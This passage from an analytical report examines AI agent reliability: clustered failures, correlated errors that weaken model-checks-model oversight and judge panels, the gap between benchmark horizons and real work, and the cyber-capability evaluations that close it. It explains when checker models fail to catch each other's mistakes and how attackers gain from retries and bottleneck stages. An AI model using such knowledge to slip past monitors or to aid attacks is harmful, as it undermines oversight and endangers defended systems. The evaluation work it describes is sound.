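| 70% | 17% to 70% | almost 0% to 70% |
| 95% | 77% to 95% | 0.6% to 95% |
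| 99% | 95% to 99% | 37% to 99% |

When an agent is 99% accurate, we learn little from measuring its consistency if it will do the task five times, but a great deal if it will do the task every working day. Accuracy also doesn't limit how severe the failures are, since the remaining 1% of runs could all be disasters.

Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that reliability isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and an agent that varies its approach may get around obstacles that stop a more rigid one. They suggest leaving out the dimensions of reliability that don't suit the purpose.

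### Failures that cluster within a task

Longer jobs often have several requirements, and an agent that misses one may be more likely to miss others. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory information. In one example, another agent uses old data to report that a software update went well, while the live dashboard shows it failing. Each task has five or six required checks on average, and a model passes only if it meets all of them.

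If checks failed independently, a model's pass rate on the checks would determine how many tasks it should be expected to complete. All 15 models completed far more tasks than expected under that assumption.

| Model | Checks passed | Tasks passed if checks were independent | Tasks actually passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 13.8% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0% | 10.8% | 25.2% |
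| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.0% | 7.6% | 18.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 55.8% | 6.5% | 21.8% |

Failed checks cluster in some tasks, while other tasks have none. Kimi K3 passed fewer checks than Gemini 3.6 Flash but completed more tasks, because its failures were more concentrated. The gap in completed tasks is about three points and could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that Kimi K3's failures cluster more than the average model's.

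Lai and colleagues measure clustering by the co-failure lift, which is how much more likely than chance a second check is to fail once one has failed. On short tasks, the lift was significantly above 1 for 11 of the 15 models and reached 2.1 for Claude Opus 5. On long tasks, it was close to 1 for all 15. The researchers conclude that an early mistake tends to ruin a short task, while long tasks fail through separate mistakes.

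That explanation is plausible, but the lift shows only that checks fail together, which also happens when some tasks are harder than others. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lift of 1.42 across all tasks but only 1.00 to 1.09 within the easy, medium and hard groups, so almost all of its clustering came from differences in task difficulty. The paper describes these groups in two ways, by task length and by how other models did. If most checks fail on the tasks in the hard group, its lift could not be much higher than 1, since the maximum is 1.25 when 80% of checks fail.

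Whatever its cause, clustering changes the calculation for model B from the first section. B gets 80% of easy steps right, which gives it an 11% chance of completing ten in a row if failures are independent. Suppose instead that B gets 98% of steps right on half of its jobs and 62% on the other half. The average is still 80%, but B now completes all ten steps 41% of the time. The share of jobs with four or more failed steps also rises, from 12% to 28%. A forecast that assumes independence therefore underestimates how often B will complete a job flawlessly and how often it will do very badly.

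Models failed especially often at closing actions, such as releasing a file they had locked or handing a task over to another agent. Even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of these actions. Because such failures are predictable, a firm could guard against them, for example by having an ordinary program release the locks.

### Errors shared between models

Developers often use one model to check another, and disagreement between the two then serves as a warning. The check fails when both models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

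both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the result depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation | Both accept the false claim | Share of the better model's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The middle row is close to reality. Across 15 open models and five sets of true and false claims, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' answers. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The models judged fixed statements, but the researchers expect that errors may correlate more when one model reviews another's writing.

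A common remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing an accurate checker matters more than choosing one from another developer. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) give one reason to be wary of pairs from the same family. Small and large Qwen2.5 models made similar mixes of mistake types in mathematics, as did small and large Llama models, though this doesn't show that they failed the same questions.

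### Large panels and few independent votes

Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for nine independent voters with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

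Tasks with firmer answers give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and removing questions with doubtful answer keys barely changed this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

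Correlations between pairs of models can't show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, all three miss question 1, and each also misses a different question alone. In the second, each pair misses a different question together, and all three models get the fourth right. Every model misses two questions in both cases, and every pair has one miss in common, but all three fail together only in the first case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right at most 1 − β of the time.

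Chen tested 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500. Every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The exact rate is doubtful, because Akhtar and colleagues found that the best model missed only four of all 500 problems. Some of the 17 failures probably come from how Chen collected or graded the answers. When the models in Chen's study were equally accurate, a mixed group did better than repeated samples from a single model.

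The way researchers run a test can also create shared failures. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Rotating the answer options showed that the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Ali found little else, so multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how much missing knowledge models share.

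### Finding shared errors

Evaluators can measure how well a second model exposes the first one's mistakes by leaving out the questions that both get right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs each model five times and, among all pairs of attempts in which at least one is wrong, counts how often both give the same wrong answer. The method requires an answer key, which a company usually doesn't have for its everyday work.

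High confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of them wrong, and most of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models were given with high confidence. The sample is too small to establish how common this is.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect shared errors between two models without an answer key. They show both models a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. Suppose both models accept the false statement in ten pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check detects those six shared errors. It misses the other four because at least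 one model rejects the true statement and so doesn't contradict itself.

The check therefore gives a minimum, which is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to find the remaining shared errors. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only about 65% on new ones. For work such as software or arithmetic, running the code or redoing the sum with a calculator can catch errors that no second model would detect.

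## Do breakdown points predict reliability in real use?

A firm that reads about a two-hour time horizon usually wants to know whether it can hand its own two-hour jobs to the model. That inference needs three premises:

- The firm's jobs have a place on the test's difficulty scale.
- Success falls along that scale at work as it did in the test.
- The curve is accurate at the success rate the jobs require.

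If all three are true, the firm can tell from a job's length how likely the model is to complete it. The most detailed evidence comes from AI companies, whose researchers now use agents throughout the working day.

### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how coding agents perform on work the company's researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results, which count tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in.

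| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, describes the method. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. If those made up a fifth of all tasks, a reported success rate of 46% could mean a rate anywhere from 37% to 57% across all tasks.

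OpenAI reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks between January and July involved at least one human intervention. The success rate without human help is the right one to compare with METR's tests, in which agents work alone, but it understates how often researchers got what they wanted.

In both months, agents failed more often on the longer tasks, as the time-horizon method assumes. METR's formula can turn each month's two success rates into a rough curve of success rate against task length, if each group's geometric midpoint (2.8 hours for the shorter tasks, 5.7 for the longer ones) is used as its task length.

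| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

October's slope is close to the roughly 0.6 that METR's published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. This supports the second premise only modestly, because a two-parameter curve always fits two points exactly, so the fit doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data.

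On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months. A firm that needs an 80% success rate would therefore have noticed much less progress than one that can accept 50%.

### Choosing what to delegate

Researchers decide which tasks to give to agents, and their choices changed during the year. The Rundown AI notes that better choices could explain some of the improvement. Suppose agents succeed on 55% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that suit them and on 7% of the rest. If the share of delegated tasks that suited them rose from a third in March to four fifths in October, the success rate would rise from 23% to 45% without any improvement in the agents.

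The figures could also understate the agents' progress. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time, and people who trust an agent more may also give it harder work of the same length. METR's results on its own tasks, which no researcher picks to suit the agent, also rose quickly during 2026, so better delegation is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by saving a sample of delegated tasks from March and running October's agents on them. A firm planning to use an agent has a related problem, because its employees will learn to avoid the tasks the agent does badly. The success rate the firm observes after six months will therefore depend on both the agent's ability and the employees' judgement about which tasks to give it.

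The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. On October's curve, tasks would have to be about 40 times as long for the success rate to fall that far. Some of the difference may come from length, since checking a training run is probably quicker than writing inference code. But a firm that knew only how long the two jobs take people would probably misjudge how well the agents do at both.

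Other evidence casts doubt on a single scale. One of the researchers behind METR's time horizons notes that a model's success rate did not correlate with a job's price on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and METR had no explanation for the result. The same researcher estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

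### The thirty-fold gap

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI's agents achieve inside the company. The ratio for Google is 41, based on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Both comparisons use internal figures and benchmark estimates for the same models.

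Naam also estimates that the best benchmark horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons would then be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's figure for OpenAI seems reasonable, since the two-point curve above gives 16 minutes.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also describes limited automation, with some components becoming automated while humans remain involved. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. This fits a short internal horizon, but it concerns the pace of the whole research process. An agent could become much better at hour-long tasks without speeding up research if people still had to decide what to try next.

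#### Converting one index into another

Naam calculates benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines average scores from many tests, into METR-style horizons, rather than by running the models on METR's tasks. Two models with the same ECI score therefore get the same horizon at every success rate, even if one fails more gradually than the other. This means the comparison partly tests average scores expressed in hours.

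Naam's conversion probably overestimates the horizons of the strongest models. In November, METR measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its new tasks. Naam's conversion gives nearly the same length at 80% success, for a date almost three months earlier. With slopes between 0.6 and 1.2, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 8.5 hours. That is still 13 to 43 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, but much less than the 133 times implied by Naam's conversion.

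#### Differences between companies

Naam has no matching data for Anthropic, whose models may be ahead of those at OpenAI and Google. This weakens the 133-fold ratio, which compares the best model from any company with the agents at one company. It doesn't affect the 33-fold ratio, because both of its figures are for the same models.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It shows how widely Anthropic uses Claude, but it can't be converted into a horizon because it doesn't include how often delegated tasks fail at each length.

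#### Impossible tasks

Some delegated tasks have no solution. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in someone else's system, or for an experiment that needs data the company doesn't have. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests, but they remain in everyday work, where they cap an agent's success rate as broken tasks do in a test.

The next table uses OpenAI's October figures to show how much this might matter. The same share of tasks is assumed to be impossible at every length, and the curve is fitted to the rest.

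| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

Impossible tasks alone are unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap, because even if nearly a third of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be only about five times as long. Impossible tasks also matter less to a firm deciding what to delegate than to a researcher measuring ability, because the firm will have its own impossible tasks and will rarely know in advance which they are.

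#### Whose hour?

A larger part of the gap may come from how METR measures the length of a task, which is by timing skilled people who are new to the project. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), compared such people with the maintainers of METR's own code on a small number of real jobs. The newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. A job that takes a maintainer 12 minutes could therefore count as one to about three and a half hours on METR's scale.

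If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about two to seven times. Impossible tasks could account for much of that gap. The size of this correction is uncertain because OpenAI reports only that it estimates the time "a human" would take. But Naam's ratio doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33 by METR's own standard.

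Naam is right about the practical consequence, though. An experienced employee who reads "six hours" in a benchmark report will think of six hours of their own work, and OpenAI's evidence suggests that an agent's reliability on tasks that take such an employee six hours is far below 80%. A firm can calibrate the scale by giving an agent a few dozen past jobs of known length and finding the length at which the agent's success rate falls below the required level.

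### Passing a test and doing acceptable work

A benchmark's grader may also accept work that an employer would send back. For an August 2025 research note on algorithmic and holistic evaluation, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. When people reviewed the code that had passed, they found none of it ready to merge into the project. It often did what the task required, but it had too few tests, poor formatting or documentation, or other quality problems.

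Zero merges in 18 tasks is still compatible with a true merge rate of about 15%, and the model is from early 2025. But the result still shows how much the two standards can differ. An automatic grader usually checks what the code does, while a maintainer also has to work with the code for years.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, uses the stricter standard of whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison of models that November. At that rate, a firm with similar tasks that merged every change without review would accept about as many bad changes as good ones.

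A stricter standard most affects horizons at high success rates. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours with a slope of 0.6, and a maintainer would reject one in ten solutions that pass the tests.

| Required success rate | Horizon for passing tests | Horizon for acceptable work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | none |

The rejections shorten the 50% horizon by less than a third but the 80% horizon by two thirds. The 90% horizon disappears, because even perfect performance on the tests would only just reach that rate. An evaluator could measure the horizon for passing tests precisely and still greatly overestimate the horizon for usable work.

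Benchmarks may also favour tidy tasks, as Naam argues. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. But their success improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, so messiness seemed to lower performance more than it slowed progress.

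That similarity may not last. METR points out that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so automatically graded tests tend to resemble the work models have practised most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way.

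### How reliable does the work have to be?

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks. In October, median use was $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI. This can make sense when someone can check the results with little effort.

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the researcher does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. With a 46% success rate, the expected human time is 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours. Delegating saves about a third of the researcher's time and would save some time at any success rate above 11%.

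If nobody can check the work and an undetected failure takes 150 hours to repair, delegating the same three-hour task saves time only when the chance of failure is below 2%. METR likewise notes that some tasks need a success rate above 98% before automation is worthwhile, particularly when reliability is critical and results are hard to verify.

The success rate a user needs depends on how hard the output is to check and how much harm a missed error would do, and no benchmark can set it. A researcher with good tests may need to know little more than the 50% horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A firm that uses the output unchecked needs to know the task length at which the model almost always succeeds, and estimates are least reliable there.

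Small samples make this worse. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks with estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons passed through in 2025. If a model solved seven of 14 such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 23% to 77%. METR has since enlarged its suite, but a firm that needs 98% reliability on one kind of job would still have to run its own tests.

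The time saved also doesn't grow in proportion to the horizon. Even if an agent with twice the horizon needs half as many interventions, METR expects it to fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human work. A success curve doesn't show how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and repairing, so estimating the time saved requires records of these.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

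Driverless cars offer a test of the same ideas in a field with far more deployment experience. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November.

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time in 2026, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

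These incidents don't contradict the average, because it measured injury crashes and they caused none. But a low crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation that contributes almost nothing to the total. Cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistake in that situation, whereas one human driver's misreading of a road closure doesn't spread to other drivers.

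A breakdown point based on trip length would not have predicted the failure either, since a closed lane can appear at any point in a trip. A stress test that marked closures in less and less familiar ways might have predicted it. California matched its response to the failure by restricting the cars on freeways and leaving the rest of the service running, which makes sense only if reliability differs between conditions.

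### Breakdown points against headline accuracy

A buyer may want to choose between models, or to choose which tasks to give a model it already has. It helps to consider these two uses separately when judging whether breakdown points predict real reliability better than average scores do.

A horizon often tells us no more than an average when we are choosing between models. Suppose all models attempt the same tasks and share one slope, which is the assumption that gave METR its best predictions. Each model's fitted horizon then depends only on its weighted total of successes, so two models with the same weighted average have the same horizon. Expressing the average in hours makes it easier to interpret, but doesn't help distinguish models A and B from the first section.

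Separate slopes could distinguish them, but METR's suite is too small for that. The agent reliability study shows that models can be more or less consistent and robust than their accuracy suggests. Those measurements also came from tests, so they don't show which figure better predicts an agent's performance for a customer.

A model's average score can't help people choose which tasks to give it, because the score is the same for every task. The ADeLe study is still the best direct comparison. Its demand levels helped predict successes even on unfamiliar benchmarks, but those tasks were also benchmark items rather than tasks from real use.

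In OpenAI's October figures on real work, agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the two groups were equal in size, a forecaster who knew only the average would give every task a 40.5% chance of success. Knowing each task's length as well would reduce the mean squared error of the forecasts by only about 1%, because the two success rates differ so little. Length would help more if tasks ranged from minutes to days.

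The same calculation gives a reduction of 29% for equal numbers of training-run checks (79% success) and complex inference tasks (25% success). The news report may include these two categories because their success rates were so far apart, so the typical benefit of knowing the kind of task is probably smaller. Still, it makes sense for a firm to record success by type of work before it refines its estimates of task length.

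No published study appears to have randomly assigned several models with similar average scores but different failure profiles to the same real tasks, then checked whether the averages or the profiles better predicted the failures. That comparison would settle whether breakdown points predict reliability in deployment. The lack of evidence also makes public disputes hard to judge. Google launched Gemini 4 on 30 September with impressive benchmark scores. The next day, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported complaints about its performance in real use. Without results for individual tasks, outsiders can't tell whether the critics had found a weakness that the benchmarks miss or had simply remembered the failures.

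OpenAI's data come closer, but they cover one company's agents and tasks, and the researchers chose what to delegate. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) listed among the organisation's aims to better understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities. Its staff have since extended their tests to work that is harder to score, which should show whether a horizon on checkable tasks carries over to the parts of a job that rely heavily on judgement. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the agent reliability study, welcomed that change and said a full understanding would take much more work.

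## Do breakdown points predict dangerous capability?

A model must fail rarely to be dependable, but an attacker can discard failed attempts. The risk of misuse therefore depends on whether the model can ever get through the hardest part of a harmful project.

Breakdown points seem well suited to predicting dangerous capability because an attack is usually a chain of steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a model succeeds 95% of the time on four of them but only 2% of the time on the fifth. Its average is 76%, yet it completes the whole chain in fewer than 2% of attempts. A model that succeeds 70% of the time on every stage has a lower average but completes the chain 17% of the time. The average hides the stage that limits the attack, especially when most test items come from the easy stages.

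According to this bottleneck argument, a model can't carry out the project if one necessary step is well beyond its breakdown point. The argument fails if an attacker can keep trying until the step succeeds or get it done another way. It also fails if the model did worse in the test than it could have.

### Finding the bottleneck

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the argument into a testing method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical patterns of attack. For each, they used incident records and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers. They then selected 50 unpublished challenges that test the skills needed at those stages. The last step is to estimate how much a model would reduce an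 attacker's costs.

A model can make an attack easier without completing it, so the time each stage takes matters. If an attack takes a skilled team 100 hours, 70 of them on one stage, a model that does all the other stages by itself saves 30 hours, while a model that only halves the time spent on that 70-hour stage saves 35.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges (22%). Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection but only 6% on exploiting software flaws. The overall score would not have shown which stage limited the model. The researchers judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

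### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The same distinction between stages helped settle part of an argument about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic reported a large improvement in the model's ability both to find software flaws and to exploit them. An attacker needs both abilities to use an unknown flaw.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

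This index is built from average scores, so averages can reveal a jump in a dangerous ability if the items test that ability and are hard enough. The gap between the two models was hard to see on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them, because those benchmarks were nearly saturated, but it was visible on newer ones where higher scores were still possible.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing software came with up to $100 million in credits, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four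 false ones.

Epoch AI concludes that the model is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. If so, exploiting them was the tighter bottleneck, and the jump in exploitation matters more than a similar jump in finding flaws would have. A count of discovered flaws can't show this, because it rises with spending as well as with ability.

### Whole attacks in simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on complete attack chains in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to work without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude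 Opus 4.6.

These figures imply that the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had a 30% chance of finishing, its unfinished attempts would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The later steps were therefore probably harder than the early ones. However, attempts also ended when the agent used up its token allowance, which would also produce late stops, and seven attempts are too few to locate a bottleneck.

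Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the network that runs ordinary computers, so the test couldn't show whether it could attack the industrial part. When a model gets stuck at one step in a chain, evaluators can't tell whether it would also have failed at later ones. They can test those later steps by starting some attempts further along.

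AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no route deliberately planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

Such a sudden change is less surprising in a chain, where small gains in accuracy per step compound. With 32 equally hard steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right finishes 3% of the time. At 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. The fact that a model has never completed a chain is therefore little indication of how close it is to completing one.

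The security company Irregular sorts its FrontierCyber challenges, which use real software and hardware, into difficulty tiers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates.

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the tiers don't reflect what is difficult for it except at the very top. GPT-6 Astra's success rate drops below 50% between easy and medium, but it still solves almost two in five hard challenges, which the breakdown point alone doesn't show.

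### Trying again

A 50% threshold is too high for an attacker who can keep trying. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a task and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.99^k

The chance of at least one success is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An evaluator who ran the task ten times would have a 90% chance of seeing only failures.

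METR's formula shows how far retries could move a breakdown point. A model needs a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt to have an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1.2 has that 6.7% chance on tasks that take a person 18 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the task length rises to 161 hours. Both lengths exceed those of most tasks METR used to fit its curves, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

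They also depend on attempts being independent, which is often not the case. GPT-5, for example, repeatedly failed the same METR tasks. The next table shows four ways a model could have an average success rate of 1%.

| Success rates on individual tasks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 9.6% | 95% |
| 2% on half of tasks, 0% on the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 50% |
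| 10% on a tenth of tasks, 0% on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% on one task in 100, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Only repeated attempts show which row a model is in.

Even the last row is reassuring only to someone defending a particular target. An attacker who will accept any target can try 300 different ones once each. If those targets are a random sample, the chance of at least one success is 95% in every row.

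An attacker who retries must also be able to recognise a success. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time, and a checking program accepts every real success and 5% of failures. Out of 300 attempts, the program would pass about three real successes and 15 false ones, leaving the attacker 18 results to examine instead of 300. In computer security, checking is often quick, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Where a result takes weeks of laboratory work to check, a 1% success rate is much less useful.

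Failed attempts may also alert the defender. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 5% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most 17%, however many attempts they make. AISI's April tests had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert, so they couldn't measure this effect.

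### Getting the missing step elsewhere

The bottleneck depends on who is using the model, because an attacker doesn't have to rely on it for every step. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on each of four stages and 2% of the time on the fifth has less than a 2% chance of completing the whole chain. If a person with a 90% chance of success does the fifth stage instead, the chance rises to 73%. For experts who lack only one skill, only the model's success rate on that skill matters.

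Tools can fill gaps too, as programs did for long Tower of Hanoi solutions. One ability can also make up for a weakness in another. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview reported few false flaws partly because it is very good at writing exploits, which it can use to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

People still did much of the checking in spring 2026. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% across its products when it used Mythos and two other models. The rate fell after the company trained the models on the environment they were searching. Another security company, XBOW, found Mythos less powerful at confirming exploits than at its other tasks. Both companies were defenders with expert staff. An amateur attacker would have found the same false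 reports harder to sort out, so testing the model alone could overstate the danger from amateurs and understate the danger from experts.

### Failures that don't show inability

A model may fail a test because the evaluator didn't get its best work out of it. Elicitation is the effort to get that work, through better tools, better instructions and larger token budgets. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute measures cyber time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do.

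Six tasks in that suite would take an expert eight hours or more. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth every time, so its earlier failure on that task came from the cap rather than a limit of its ability. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would still improve results.

A new version of a model can overturn a negative result just as quickly. When AISI received a snapshot of Mythos Preview from later in its development, the success rate on The Last Ones rose from three in ten to six in ten. The model also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. AISI published both sets of results within about a month of each other.

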